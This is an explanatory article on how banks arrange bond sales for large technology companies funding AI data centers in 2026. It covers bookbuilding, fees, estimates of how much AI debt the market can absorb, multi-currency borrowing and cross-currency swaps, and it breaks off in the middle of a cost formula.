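# How banks sell the growing AI debt of large technology companies

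## What Reuters reported in June 2026, and how a bond is sold

Large technology companies raise part of the money for their artificial intelligence (AI) data centers by selling bonds. A bond is a loan divided into tradable pieces. The buyer lends money today, and the borrower pays interest at regular intervals and repays the full sum on a fixed date, called the maturity. Companies hire banks to find buyers, settle the interest rate and divide the bonds among the buyers. In 2026 this work became much harder because banks had to sell far more debt than before for the hyperscalers, the very large cloud and data center companies (here Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). These companies' spending was growing faster than their operating cash flow.

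In Reuters' *Banks get creative and look further afield as AI-fueled debt soars*, published on June 29, 2026, Tatiana Bautzer and Gertrude Chavez-Dreyfuss reported two ways bankers were coping with the growing debt. Hyperscalers were selling bonds in many currencies besides the US dollar, to reach more investors and avoid saturating the American market. For AI startups and data center operators, bankers were arranging bonds around leases. A tenant agrees to rent a data center, sometimes before construction begins, and investors lend against the expected rent.

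Both methods predated that week. Cody Gunsch, who runs North American leveraged finance capital markets at Morgan Stanley, told Reuters that the first lease deals were done in 2025, with a structure borrowed from construction loans, and that banks had since sold about 15 of them. Companies had also sold bonds in several currencies at the same time for many years. According to Bloomberg's *$300 Billion AI Debt Binge Spreads From Wall Street to Tokyo*, published in May, they usually did so only once, to pay for a large acquisition. In 2026, by contrast, individual companies planned to do so repeatedly.

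Three of the five people quoted in the Reuters report work for banks that sell such debt. Teddy Hodgson, co-head of investment-grade debt at Morgan Stanley, said Alphabet and Amazon had spread their borrowing across Europe, Canada and Asia. Scott Schulte of Barclays thought AI debt was still a small part of all outstanding bonds, however large its share of new sales. The other two people quoted manage bond portfolios. Jeff Given of Manulife Investment Management expected the borrowing to continue for as long as the companies kept raising their spending. Victoria Fernandez of Crossmark Global Investments saw strong demand for the hyperscalers' bonds, but would become concerned if companies started "coming to the bond market over and over again". Hodgson said clients had a similar worry about how much more debt these companies will need if they are now issuing shares as well.

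The companies said little. Amazon told Reuters that it regularly evaluates its operating plan and makes financing decisions to match, almost exactly what it had told Bloomberg in May. Alphabet pointed to remarks its executives had made while selling new shares. In Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026), chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi put the company's debt at just over $100 billion across six major currencies, and chief executive Sundar Pichai said operating cash flow, debt and the share sale would together pay for its investments. Neither company mentioned a fear of overloading the dollar market in its response. Bankers gave that explanation, telling Bloomberg they were pushing technology executives to borrow abroad partly to avoid a glut at home. They may well be right, but they also earn fees on the sales.

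### Two kinds of borrower

Amazon appears in both halves of the Reuters report, once as a borrower and once as a tenant. In March 2026 it borrowed €14.5 billion in its own name. In June, Stingray Compute, owned by the data center operator Cipher Digital, borrowed $810 million against a data center lease to Amazon. Stingray, not Amazon, owes that money to the bondholders.

Credit ratings separate the two markets. Rating agencies grade borrowers and their bonds by how likely investors are to get their money back. A grade of BBB- or better (Baa3 on Moody's scale) counts as investment grade, which many insurers and pension funds require. Bonds with lower grades are called high yield because they pay more interest to make up for a greater risk of default. The hyperscalers' own bonds are investment grade, while Gunsch's 15 or so lease deals went to high-yield investors.

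Alphabet's notes are senior unsecured debt, so holders depend on the earnings of the whole company and have no claim on a particular building or contract. The holder of a lease-backed bond depends on one project getting built and one tenant paying rent. Morgan Stanley has separate heads for the two businesses, Hodgson for investment grade and Gunsch for leveraged finance, the trade's name for lending to lower-rated companies.

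### What the $60 billion counts

Bautzer and Chavez-Dreyfuss wrote in the Reuters report that companies "such as" Amazon and Alphabet had issued $60 billion of bonds in multiple currencies over 12 months. They did not say whether the sum included dollar bonds or which other companies it covered.

It cannot include all the dollar bonds. Alphabet filed to raise $17.5 billion in the US in November 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tech companies tap debt markets to fund AI and cloud expansion* (2026). Amazon raised $15 billion that month and another $37 billion in March 2026, according to IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026). Alphabet (2026) listed a further $20 billion of dollar notes in its quarterly filing for the period through June. These four sales alone total $89.5 billion.

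Counting only the bonds that the two companies sold in foreign currencies fits much better. Alphabet's filing lists $31.8 billion of these for the first half of 2026, and Morningstar's *How Amazon and Alphabet Are Borrowing Billions in Europe for AI* gives €6.5 billion for Alphabet's euro sale in November 2025. Amazon's share consists of its March euro bonds, a Swiss franc sale, and a Canadian dollar sale. The size of the Swiss franc sale comes from Bloomberg Tax's *Amazon Sells Swiss Franc Bond Offering in Record Six Parts* (2026), and Smith (2026) reported the Canadian dollar sale on June 9 in *Amazon issues record-setting Canadian dollar-denominated corporate bond deal*.

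| Non-dollar bonds, July 2025 to June 2026 | Amount | Billions of US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, euros, November 2025 | €6.5 billion | 7.4 |
| Alphabet, five currencies, first half of 2026 | various | 31.8 |
| Amazon, euros, March 2026 | €14.5 billion | 16.6 |
| Amazon, Swiss francs, May 2026 | CHF 2.82 billion | 3.6 |
| Total without Amazon's Canadian sale | | 59.4 |
| Amazon, Canadian dollars, June 2026 | C$14 billion | 10.0 |
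| Total with it | | 69.4 |

(The euro rows use the exchange rate printed with the Reuters report.)

The "$60 billion" therefore most likely refers to the two companies' non-dollar bonds, counted before Amazon's Canadian sale of June 8. The June 29 report credits Alphabet with the Canadian dollar borrowing record, which Amazon had broken three weeks earlier. That sentence matches one in Reuters' *AI debt sales reshape global corporate bond markets* (2026), published on June 2, so some of the material probably predates the Canadian sale. This is an inference, and Reuters may have counted differently or included smaller sales by other companies.

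Bloomberg's figure from May looks the same, but it includes debt in dollars. Bloomberg reported that Alphabet alone would have raised "close to $60 billion" in four months once it finished a sale in yen. That looks too high. Alphabet's filing shows $20.0 billion in dollars and $31.8 billion in other currencies for the whole first half of the year, or $51.8 billion in total. The yen sale was still open when Bloomberg published, but it raised only ¥576.5 billion, about $3.6 billion, and would have had to be about three times as large to close the gap. Alphabet's euro sale the previous November was roughly the size of the gap, but it falls outside the four months. Bloomberg gave no breakdown that would explain the difference.

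Ashkenazi's $100 billion figure is Alphabet's total debt at one point in time, including older bonds. At the end of June, a little over half of that debt was in dollars.

### The numbers on a bond

A bond's coupon is the interest it pays each year. Its yield is the annual return an investor earns by buying at today's price and holding to maturity. The spread is the part of that yield above a reference rate. The reference rate is usually either what a government pays to borrow for the same period or a swap rate, which is a benchmark from the market where banks exchange fixed for floating interest.

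Suppose a company borrows for ten years when the US government pays 4.00%. Investors want something extra from a company, since it might fail, and settle for 0.80 of a percentage point. Traders count in basis points, each a hundredth of a percentage point, so the spread is 80 basis points and the yield 4.80%. On a $1,000 bond the company pays a coupon of $48 a year and returns the $1,000 at the end. (Alphabet's dollar notes from early 2026 happen to carry an average coupon of 4.80%, over an average of 15 years.)

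The coupon is fixed at $48, so the bond's price changes when investors want a different yield. If they soon want 130 basis points over the government rate from the same company, and that rate hasn't changed, a new buyer will pay only about $962. At that price, the $48 a year and the $38 gain at maturity together yield 5.30%. The company loses nothing on the bond it has already sold, but it will have to pay about 5.30% on its next one.

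Most large bond sales are split into several tranches, each with its own maturity and interest rate. Amazon's March sale had 19 tranches in two currencies.

### From mandate to trading

A sale begins when the company chooses its banks. Banks usually compete for the job, called the mandate, according to IOSCO's *Conflicts of interest and associated conduct risks* (2020), a report by the international body of securities regulators. Amazon chose BNP Paribas, Deutsche Bank and JPMorgan for its first Swiss franc bonds, according to Swissinfo's *Amazon Prepares to Sell First Swiss Franc Bond in AI Push*. Companies that borrow frequently tend to stay with banks they know. JPMorgan was one of three lead banks on Amazon's dollar sale in November 2025, and in March it coordinated both halves of the larger sale, with 26 other banks in supporting roles.

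A company needs its rating and legal documents before it announces a bond sale. A first-time or occasional borrower may spend one to two weeks presenting itself to investors. IOSCO puts issuers of high-yield bonds in this group because each bond is usually a one-off with its own terms. A frequent borrower has documents on file with the regulator and can often complete a sale within a day.

Banks may also sound out a few investors in private, mostly when markets are unsettled. An investor who agrees to hear inside information about a coming sale may lose the right to trade related bonds for a while, so some refuse.

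Then the company announces the sale and the banks publish an indication of the spread. ICMA's *Pre-sounding, bookbuilding and allocations* (2018), part of a handbook from the bond market's trade association, sets out the European practice. If the banks are unsure of demand, they start with "initial price talk", a tentative spread that they can later raise or lower. Formal price guidance follows, and investors expect the spread only to fall from there. This gives banks a good reason to start high, since raising the spread later would be awkward.

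Investors now send in their orders, which together are called the order book. European banks generally keep it open for at least an hour, and for frequent borrowers they often finish within a few hours. Alphabet's €9 billion sale in May drew orders of more than €18.3 billion, according to Treasury & Risk's *Alphabet returns to euro debt market for latest AI megabond deal* (2026). Sales are slower in Japan, where regulators told IOSCO that frequent borrowers follow much the same process as newcomers. Alphabet's yen sale ran for several days, with banks passing the order book from Tokyo to London to New York and back.

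If the book fills well, the banks tighten the price by lowering the spread. Each basis point on the $37 billion that Amazon borrowed in dollars in March is worth $3.7 million a year in interest. An investor who finds the new spread too thin can cut the order or withdraw it. Some apparently did so during Amazon's first sterling sale in September 2026. Euronext's *Amazon will raise £5.8 billion in first sterling bond sale* reports that orders stood at around £12 billion before the lead banks tightened the price and slightly less afterwards. The banks and the borrower can also use strong demand to sell more bonds. Amazon increased the size of its Swiss franc sale several times while the book was open, and the spreads ended near the middle of the ranges first offered.

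Once the company accepts a final size and spread, the banks price and allocate the bonds. They first have to work out how much of the demand is real. An investor who wants €50 million of bonds, and expects to receive half of any order, has a reason to ask for €100 million. Others order extra because they plan to resell at once for a quick profit, which traders call flipping. According to ICMA, banks remove duplicate orders, discount those that look inflated and may favor long-term holders, but some inflation can remain in the order book. So when a banker cites demand, as Gunsch did in telling Reuters that Stingray's offer was nine times oversubscribed, the figure may include inflated orders. A borrower that relies on an inflated book may accept a spread so low that the bonds fall in price as soon as trading starts.

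After allocation, investors can trade the bonds among themselves, and this trading sets the market price. Very large bond sales can move that price. Amazon's Canadian sale drew more than C$28 billion of orders but still helped widen spreads by up to three basis points, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Sells C$14 Billion in Bonds, Sets Canadian Record*.

### What the banks earn, and what they can lose

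IFR reported that banks received $84.7 million in underwriting fees and commissions on the dollar part of Amazon's March bond sale. That is about 23 cents for every $100 borrowed. IFR expected fees of more than €50 million on the euro part, or at least 34 cents per €100. These rates are low, and the fees are large only because Amazon borrowed so much.

In return, the banks underwrite the bonds, which means they agree to buy them from the company and resell them. In an ordinary investment-grade sale, their risk is limited because they have the orders in hand before they fix the price. The main risks are that the market worsens while they are still taking orders, or that a buyer fails to pay. Banks reduce the first risk by working quickly, and they rarely keep the order book open overnight.

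The banks selling Amazon's bonds in March had to wait because war in the Middle East had sent oil prices up by 30% and shut the US market for new bonds on Monday. Markets steadied overnight, and the banks announced the dollar and euro bonds at about 7:30 on Tuesday morning in New York, too late to price the euro bonds that day. A banker on the deal told IFR that they wanted the dollar sale to guide the euro sale, and accepted the risk of the market moving during the extra day. Investors placed $158 billion of orders for $53.8 billion of bonds.

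Banks also serve both the borrower, which wants a low spread, and investors, who want a high one. They advise the borrower but depend on the investors for the next sale. When IOSCO surveyed its members, 17 of the 20 that responded reported actual or potential conflicts of interest in bond sales, most clearly over pricing, allocation and the quality of information that investors receive.

Banks take much more risk when they lend their own money first and look for buyers later, because they bear the loss if demand falls before they sell the debt. Colliander (2026), in *Bankernas AI-larm*, an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, described a group led by Morgan Stanley that planned to sell $15 billion of junk-rated (high-yield) debt. The debt was tied to a Google-backed data center under construction in Texas, which the AI company Anthropic had leased. The banks intended to refinance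 the loans in the bond market as soon as the borrower had drawn them. Colliander also reported that Wall Street lenders were growing less willing to keep AI infrastructure debt on their books.

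## How much AI debt one market can take

Before a bank recommends a currency or maturity, it has to judge how many more of a company's bonds investors will buy. That depends on how much the company still needs to borrow and how much more its lenders can lend. Neither mattered much for the hyperscalers until recently, because they paid for most of their investment with cash from their own businesses. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) found in *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, that the five companies had historically carried much less debt than other American firms.

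### Spending and cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in after paying its running costs. Capital expenditure, or capex, is what it spends on long-lived assets, here mostly data centers and the chips inside them. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex. A company with negative free cash flow has to borrow, sell shares or spend its savings.

The five hyperscalers' capex rose from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025, according to Vanguard figures in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. In June, a common estimate for 2026 was about $725 billion, which IB Interview Questions' *How the AI Boom Is Financed* also gives. By July 31, the Bloomberg consensus of analysts' forecasts was $777 billion. Amazon had just raised its spending guidance, according to Ma's *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can't last forever* (2026). The consensus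 was $1.08 trillion for 2027 and between $1.15 trillion and $1.19 trillion for each of the next three years. Analysts therefore expected spending to stay above its 2027 level through 2030, so lenders could not plan on waiting out a 2027 peak.

The companies' cash flow has also grown, but not by enough. EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026) gives quarterly averages for large American data center builders from late 2024 to mid-2026. They took in $197.5 billion from operations and $30.2 billion from net new debt. They spent $196.4 billion on investment, and payouts to shareholders and additions to cash took up almost exactly the rest. That investment comes to $786 billion a year, so the figure must include much more than capex. On average, these companies could still cover their investment from operations, and they borrowed about as much as they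 paid to shareholders and added to their cash.

That will no longer be true if the forecasts for 2027 are right. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion that year and to turn positive by 2029. Matt Brill runs North American investment-grade credit at the asset manager Invesco, which may own these companies' bonds. With the $1.08 trillion capex forecast, his figure implies operating cash flow of about $880 billion. That would cover about four-fifths of capex, but the companies would also need money for any dividends, share repurchases and maturing bonds.

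Brill finds some comfort in earnings. Since the end of 2024, the hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion and their annual EBITDA by $323 billion. EBITDA means earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, and lenders often use it to judge how much debt a company can carry. It is a generous measure for a company that buys chips because it leaves out depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete. Econbrowser's *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* (2026) points out that the recovery after 2027 is only a forecast. It adds that rising bond yields hardly affected these companies while they could pay from their own cash, and that this may now change.

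### Counting the debt

Published totals for AI debt sold in 2026 range from $132 billion to more than $680 billion. The totals differ mainly because they include different borrowers, and partly because they end in different months.

Vanguard's count has the fewest borrowers, only the five hyperscalers. It also seems to leave out bonds in foreign currencies. If it included them, the other three companies would have sold only $13 billion through July, because Alphabet and Amazon sold about $119 billion in all currencies by the end of June. Brill's count, from late November, includes foreign currencies. S&P Global, whose figures Ma reported, adds "related entities" such as the chip designer Nvidia.

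Morgan Stanley's estimates, reported in The Standard (2026), cover AI-related debt worldwide. Goldman Sachs uses a narrower definition, according to dwealth.news' *The AI Investment Story Moves from Equity to Debt*. The article compares Goldman's figure with Morgan Stanley's forecast for the year, so Goldman's probably covers the full year too. The Chinese financial site 金融界 published a count of bonds from hyperscalers and data center developers in *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026), without saying who compiled it.

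The Federal Reserve's total is the largest. It counts debt tied to "advanced computing", according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) says the Fed includes public bond sales and bonds sold under Rule 144A, which lets large institutions trade securities not registered for public sale. The Fed leaves out Section 4(a)(2) private placements, which companies negotiate directly with a few investors.

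| Counter | Period in 2026 | Borrowers | Debt included | Sold so far, $ billions | Full-year estimate, $ billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard, from Bloomberg data | To July 31 | Five hyperscalers | Bonds, apparently only in dollars | 132 | – |
| S&P Global | To midyear | Hyperscalers and related companies | Bonds | 225 | 400 |
| Morgan Stanley | To May 31 | AI-related, worldwide | AI-related debt | 236 | 570 |
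| Goldman Sachs | Estimate from August | AI-related, narrower definition | AI-related debt | – | 500 |
| Brill | To late November | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle | Debt in all currencies | 229 | – |
| 金融界 | To late October | Hyperscalers and data center developers | Investment-grade and high-yield bonds | 368 | – |
| Federal Reserve | To October | Any tied to advanced computing | Public and Rule 144A debt | Over 680 | – |

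By Brill's count, Amazon and Alphabet did most of the hyperscalers' own borrowing, raising about $99 billion and $80 billion respectively. Meta and Oracle raised $25 billion each, and Microsoft sold no debt. Borrowing by data center developers probably accounts for most of the gap between Brill's $229 billion total and the $368 billion in 金融界. The remaining $300 billion or so in the Fed's total must come from other borrowers, such as chip makers, or from kinds of debt that the smaller counts leave out.

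In June, Morgan Stanley forecast $570 billion of debt for the whole year, and by October the Fed's count was well past that. The two use different definitions, so this does not prove the forecast was too low. Still, an investor who relied on it would have had a poor idea of how much debt was coming.

Estimates of AI's share of the bond market vary in the same way. Vanguard put the five hyperscalers at 11% of US investment-grade bond sales through July. The International Monetary Fund puts them at nearly 10% of investment-grade corporate sales worldwide, up from about 0.5% in 2024, according to The Culled Criterion's *IMF Maps Circular AI Financing Into the Investment-Grade Bond Market* (2026), an AI-assisted news article. The Fed's estimate is about 31%, because it counts many more AI borrowers and compares them only with nonfinancial companies, leaving out banks, which usually sell more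 bonds than any other industry. The $368 billion reported in 金融界 is less than 6% of the $6.61 trillion of bonds sold worldwide, a total that includes government bonds.

The narrow counts matter most to a bank selling Amazon's bonds when a buyer limits its holdings of Amazon, while the broad counts matter when the buyer is worried about AI as a whole.

### What limits a buyer

Many funds and insurers cap how much they will hold of any one issuer, so an investor may be unable to buy more of a company's bonds even if it likes the company and the price. For example, an insurer with a $20 billion bond portfolio and a 2% limit per company can own at most $400 million of Amazon's bonds. If it already has $350 million, it can buy only $50 million more, however high the interest rate. In Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*, Brill cited such limits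 and the limited money investors have to spend.

Most bond indexes weight each borrower in proportion to its bonds outstanding, so a company that borrows more becomes a larger part of the index. In a $10 trillion index, a company with $100 billion of bonds has a weight of 1%. If it sells another $100 billion and nothing else changes, its weight rises to almost 2%. A fund that tracks the index must then roughly double its holding of the company's bonds. If the fund's clients add no money, it has to sell other companies' bonds to do so.

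Bond indexes give a heavy borrower some automatic demand, but less than it may appear. Active managers, who choose their own bonds, can hold less than the index weight if they expect the bonds to do badly. They may be reluctant to let one company become 2% of a portfolio just because it borrowed a lot. Indexes of dollar bonds also exclude bonds in other currencies, so when Amazon borrows in Swiss francs, its weight in a dollar index stays the same and dollar index funds don't have to buy more of its bonds.

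Even buyers far below their caps can lack the cash for a large bond sale when it happens. Their cash arrives gradually, from interest payments, maturing bonds and new money from clients. US companies of all kinds sold $1.9 trillion of bonds from January through August 2026, according to figures Brill cited from the industry association SIFMA. That is about $55 billion a week. Amazon's March sale included $37 billion of dollar bonds, about two-thirds of an average week's supply. Investors can sell older bonds to raise cash, but if many do so at the same time, prices fall.

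Two large borrowers can also compete for the same buyers. Hedgeweek's *AI debt surge threatens European credit markets as bond issuance accelerates* reports that analysts warned several multibillion-euro sales at once could test demand. In the 金融界 article, Neil Sun, a portfolio manager at RBC Global Asset Management, said the hyperscalers' borrowing needs had caused the market some short-term trouble absorbing new bonds, though Sun thought their businesses remained sound.

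Long bonds can also use up a manager's limit on interest-rate risk. Duration measures this risk as roughly the percentage by which a bond's price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. For a bond that pays 5% and trades at face value, duration is about 7.7 with ten years to maturity and 15.4 with thirty. If yields rise by half a percentage point, the ten-year bond loses a little under 4% of its value and the thirty-year bond about 7%. Buying $100 million of thirty-year bonds therefore uses about as much of the manager's limit as buying $200 million of ten-year bonds.

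Many investors do not want long bonds, though life insurers and pension funds often do because they owe payments decades from now. Yet most of the bonds hyperscalers sold in 2025 had maturities above five years, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), and sales of 20- and 30-year bonds were common in 2026, according to *Chief Investment Officer*. Brill wrote that long bonds were relatively scarce at the start of the year, until heavy borrowing by technology companies and for acquisitions increased the supply. By the autumn, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was suggesting that AI companies sell fewer long-term bonds and more medium-term ones, according to Patterson and Mallaby in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*

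### A large share of sales, a small share of the market

Schulte said in the June Reuters report that AI debt was still a small part of all outstanding bonds. AI borrowers were selling about 15% of new bonds, but investors had built up their portfolios over many years, mostly with bonds from other borrowers, which suggests they still had room for more AI debt.

This is a fair description of a single moment. But if AI borrowers keep selling 15% of new bonds, their share of the whole market will move toward 15% too. How fast depends on how quickly old bonds mature. Suppose that each year borrowers sell new bonds equal to 20% of the market and repay 15% of it, so that the market grows by 5%. Suppose also that AI debt starts at 5% of the market and that borrowers repay AI bonds at the same rate as all others. After one year, AI's share of the market is

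(5% × 0.85 + 15% × 0.20) ÷ 1.05 = 6.9%.

Repeating the calculation gives the first column of results below. In the second column, AI borrowers still sell 15% of new bonds, but none of their bonds mature within the five years. In the third column, they sell 31% of new bonds, the Fed's figure for nonfinancial companies, and repay at the ordinary rate. The starting share and the market's growth are illustrative round numbers.

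| Year | 15% of sales | 15% of sales, no AI bonds mature | 31% of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 6.9% | 7.6% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 8.4% | 10.1% | 14.0% |
| 3 | 9.7% | 12.5% | 17.2% |
| 4 | 10.7% | 14.8% | 19.8% |
| 5 | 11.5% | 16.9% | 22.0% |

Even if AI borrowers account for a steady 15% of bond sales, their share of the market more than doubles in five years. That share can temporarily exceed 15% if they sell mostly long bonds, because other companies' debt matures sooner. The second column shows an extreme case, but hyperscalers prefer long maturities, so the actual share will probably fall between the first two columns.

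Vanguard estimates that the five hyperscalers' share of US investment-grade supply rose from 2% in 2024 to 6% in 2025 and 11% in the first seven months of 2026. Lichtenberg reported that the Fed estimated outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing at more than $1.1 trillion. If the Fed measured the $680 billion of new debt in the same way, around 60% of the total was less than a year old.

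Schulte's argument is most useful to an insurer checking its caps today, because those caps apply to what it already owns. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to buy a thirty-year bond, who must consider how much similar debt will be for sale in 2028 or 2029. If Brill is right that borrowing needs could start to fall in 2028, AI's share of the market would rise more slowly after two or three years. If capex stays above $1.1 trillion and earnings disappoint, that share would keep climbing.

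### J.P. Morgan's $1.7 trillion

In August 2026, J.P. Morgan analysts estimated that the hyperscalers together could sell about $1.7 trillion more investment-grade debt before investors became more worried about concentration, according to ANI's *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026). That is about twice the $800 billion in debt that Fed governor Michael Barr, quoted by Lichtenberg, expected the seven largest AI companies to have on their balance sheets by the end of the year.

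The estimate depends on J.P. Morgan's judgments that insurers had not yet reached their limits for these companies and that the investment-grade market was far less concentrated than in earlier credit cycles. Spreads on hyperscaler bonds had widened that summer. The analysts attributed this to investors trying to price a faster pace of borrowing, and did not think buyers were nearing their limits.

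Brill's figure of $229 billion over 11 months comes to about $250 billion a year, so the estimated $1.7 trillion of room would last almost seven years at the 2026 pace. It would last a little over four years at the $400 billion a year that S&P projected for a slightly wider group. Both periods extend past 2029, when Brill expects free cash flow to be positive again. If the $1.7 trillion estimate is roughly right, issuer caps alone should not stop the hyperscalers from borrowing what they need.

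J.P. Morgan's $1.7 trillion figure is for the whole group, but investors set a separate cap for each company. Microsoft had sold no bonds in 2026 by late November, and its unused room does not raise Amazon's cap. If the $1.7 trillion were split evenly among five companies, each could borrow $340 billion, and Amazon, borrowing about $99 billion a year, would reach its cap in under three and a half years. The real split is surely uneven, but the heaviest borrowers will reach their caps long before the group reaches its total.

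J.P. Morgan also has an interest in how much AI debt the market can take, since it was a lead bank on Amazon's largest bond sales. That doesn't make its estimate wrong, and its analysts acknowledged that investors had become more aggressive in demanding better prices and terms.

### Why buyers wait

Investors' main complaint is that companies will keep borrowing for AI for years and give little warning of it. Credit strategists told Baird-Remba (2026), in *AI bond deluge tests credit market’s appetite*, that this strains portfolios. J.P. Morgan's estimate of the market's total room does not address this problem, because a buyer well below its caps may still prefer to wait.

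Buyers have a reason to wait if a company may soon borrow again. A thirty-year bond with a duration of 15.4 might have a spread that pays the buyer an extra 0.8% a year. If the company returns a few months later and has to pay 10 basis points more, the price of the older bond falls by about 1.5%, a loss equal to almost two years of that extra income. Buyers could ignore this risk if they knew the company had finished borrowing for the year, but nobody outside the hyperscalers knows when they have finished, and their spending plans keep rising.

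John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, told Chief Investment Officer that if technology companies expect returns of 30% to 50% on their AI investments, they may not care much about paying another 50 or 100 basis points to borrow. Even bonds that look cheap now may therefore be "a better deal down the road". Brill wrote in November that Invesco was also holding back some cash because it expected better prices as more borrowers competed for money. When enough investors wait, a market can seem full at today's price even though few buyers have reached a formal limit.

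J.P. Morgan and the investors who complain both think buyers are demanding higher yields because they expect more debt to be issued, and Morgan Stanley said much the same in June. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the asset manager Apollo, disagreed in September. The price of insurance against a hyperscaler's default had risen, while the price of insurance against default by banks, the largest group of bond issuers, had stayed steady, so Slok concluded that investors were reassessing the hyperscalers' ability to repay. The two explanations overlap, since a company that borrows much more also becomes a riskier borrower. But the difference matters to the banks selling the debt, because finding new buyers can relieve a glut but does little for a company whose credit is getting worse.

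Selling abroad helps most when the obstacle is investors' caps on each company or the amount of cash they have to invest each week. A Swiss or Japanese insurer that has never owned an Amazon bond has its whole limit for the company free, and it invests money that would not otherwise have gone into dollar bonds. Of the $179 billion that Amazon and Alphabet raised in 2026, about $71 billion, or 40%, was in foreign currencies, by Brill's count. But those markets are much smaller than the dollar market, and they can run short of buyers too. BNP Paribas forecasts that net sales of investment-grade corporate bonds in euros (new bonds minus repayments) will rise by 83% in 2027 to €192 billion, according to Hedgeweek. The bank expects US companies to borrow €80 billion to €90 billion in that market, with large technology firms accounting for most of it.

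## Choosing the currency and the maturity

The currency and maturity of a bond largely determine who will buy it. A Canadian pension fund owes pensions in Canadian dollars, so it mostly wants assets that pay in Canadian dollars. A fund that promises its clients quick access to their money will avoid thirty-year bonds. The asset manager Aviva Investors reported strong demand from local clients for high-quality bonds in their home currencies, and the hyperscalers' foreign bonds help meet that demand.

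Companies generally pay less interest when they borrow in currencies with low interest rates. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet sold Swiss franc bonds with an average coupon of 1.06% and yen bonds at 2.65%, against 4.80% for its dollar bonds, though the maturities differ. Whether a company saves money this way depends on what it does about the exchange rate. It can keep the debt in the foreign currency and repay it from income or assets in that currency, or it can sign a contract with a bank that turns the debt into dollar debt.

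### Keeping the debt in the foreign currency

A company that earns euros can use them to pay interest on euro bonds. Alphabet can do this easily. At the exchange rates in its June accounts, the foreign bonds it sold in the first half of 2026 cost about $1.2 billion a year in interest. Its revenue over the same six months was $229.7 billion.

Repaying the principal is the larger risk. If a company borrows €1 billion when that is worth $1.14 billion and the euro then rises by 10%, it needs another $114 million to repay the debt. But if it also owns a European business worth €1 billion, the value of that business rises by $114 million in dollar terms. Accountants call this a net investment hedge and record both the gain and the loss directly in shareholders' equity, so neither affects reported profit.

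In its 2025 annual report, Alphabet listed foreign-currency debt among its tools for managing currency risk, along with forwards, options and swaps. It estimated that a 10% adverse move in exchange rates would change the value of its net investment hedges by $2.9 billion, up from $660 million a year earlier, and expected the value of its foreign subsidiaries to change in the opposite direction. The same move would have cost it $671 million on foreign assets and debts that its hedges did not fully cover.

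At the end of 2025, Alphabet was using $15.4 billion of foreign-currency debt, nearly all it had, as net investment hedges, which offset currency gains and losses on its foreign subsidiaries. By June 30, 2026, it was using $23.8 billion this way, just over half of its $45.9 billion of foreign-currency bonds. The dollar value of this debt fell by $804 million in the first half of 2026, offsetting losses on the subsidiaries. Over the same period, Alphabet cut the derivatives it held for this purpose from $14.2 billion to $11.5 billion, so its bonds may have replaced some of them.

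Alphabet may be holding foreign cash against the other $22.1 billion, or it may have swapped some of that debt into dollars. It probably did not swap most of the debt, because its foreign-currency bonds grew by about $30 billion in six months while the face value of its currency hedging contracts fell from $94.1 billion to $93.4 billion. However, it could have added swaps on the new debt while letting other contracts expire.

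In the filing, Alphabet mentions cross-currency swaps only as hedges of its foreign subsidiaries. In these swaps it pays foreign currency and receives dollars, which makes its dollar debt behave like foreign-currency debt rather than the reverse.

Some currencies are also easier to match than others. Alphabet named the Australian dollar, pound, Canadian dollar, euro and yen among its main exposures. It did not name the Swiss franc, so it may have fewer franc assets to set against its franc bonds.

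Amazon has much less experience with foreign-currency debt. It had $68.8 billion of long-term debt at the end of 2025, all but $836 million of it in dollar notes, according to its accounts as republished by edgar.tools. Almost all of its foreign-currency bonds therefore date from 2026. Amazon has large retail businesses in the euro area, Britain and Canada, so it could pay interest on bonds in those currencies from local sales.

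### How a cross-currency swap works

A company that wants dollar debt can sell a foreign bond and sign a cross-currency swap with a bank. Suppose it sells a five-year, €1 billion bond with a 3.29% coupon when a euro is worth $1.14.

1. **At the start**, the company gives the bank the €1 billion it has raised and receives $1.14 billion.
2. **Each year**, the bank pays the company €32.9 million, which the company passes on to its bondholders. In return, the company pays the bank interest in dollars.
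3. **At maturity**, the company returns the $1.14 billion and receives €1 billion, which it uses to repay the bondholders.

Both exchanges of principal use the original rate of $1.14, so the company pays $1.14 billion in the second exchange whether the euro has risen to $1.30 or fallen to $1.00.

The company still depends on the bank to keep paying. If the bank failed after the euro had risen, the company would have to replace the swap at a worse price. Companies and banks often reduce this risk by posting collateral, meaning cash or securities that the other side can keep after a default. But a company may then have to find cash at short notice if the euro falls and the swap loses value.

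### What the debt costs after the swap

The swap removes most of the apparent saving from a low foreign interest rate. Suppose a company borrows ¥160 for a year at 2% and exchanges it for $1. It will owe ¥163.2. To remove the currency risk, it agrees today on an exchange rate for buying those yen in a year. If one-year dollar interest rates are 4%, the agreed exchange rate will be about ¥156.9 to the dollar, so the ¥163.2 will cost $1.04. The company therefore pays 4%, as it would on a dollar loan. If the exchange rate were better for the company, traders could make a riskless profit by borrowing yen and lending dollars.

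Longer swaps follow the same logic, with two additions. The company pays its bondholders a spread, and the swap market charges or pays a premium for exchanging currencies. The approximate cost is

dollar cost = dollar floating rate + k × (s − b).

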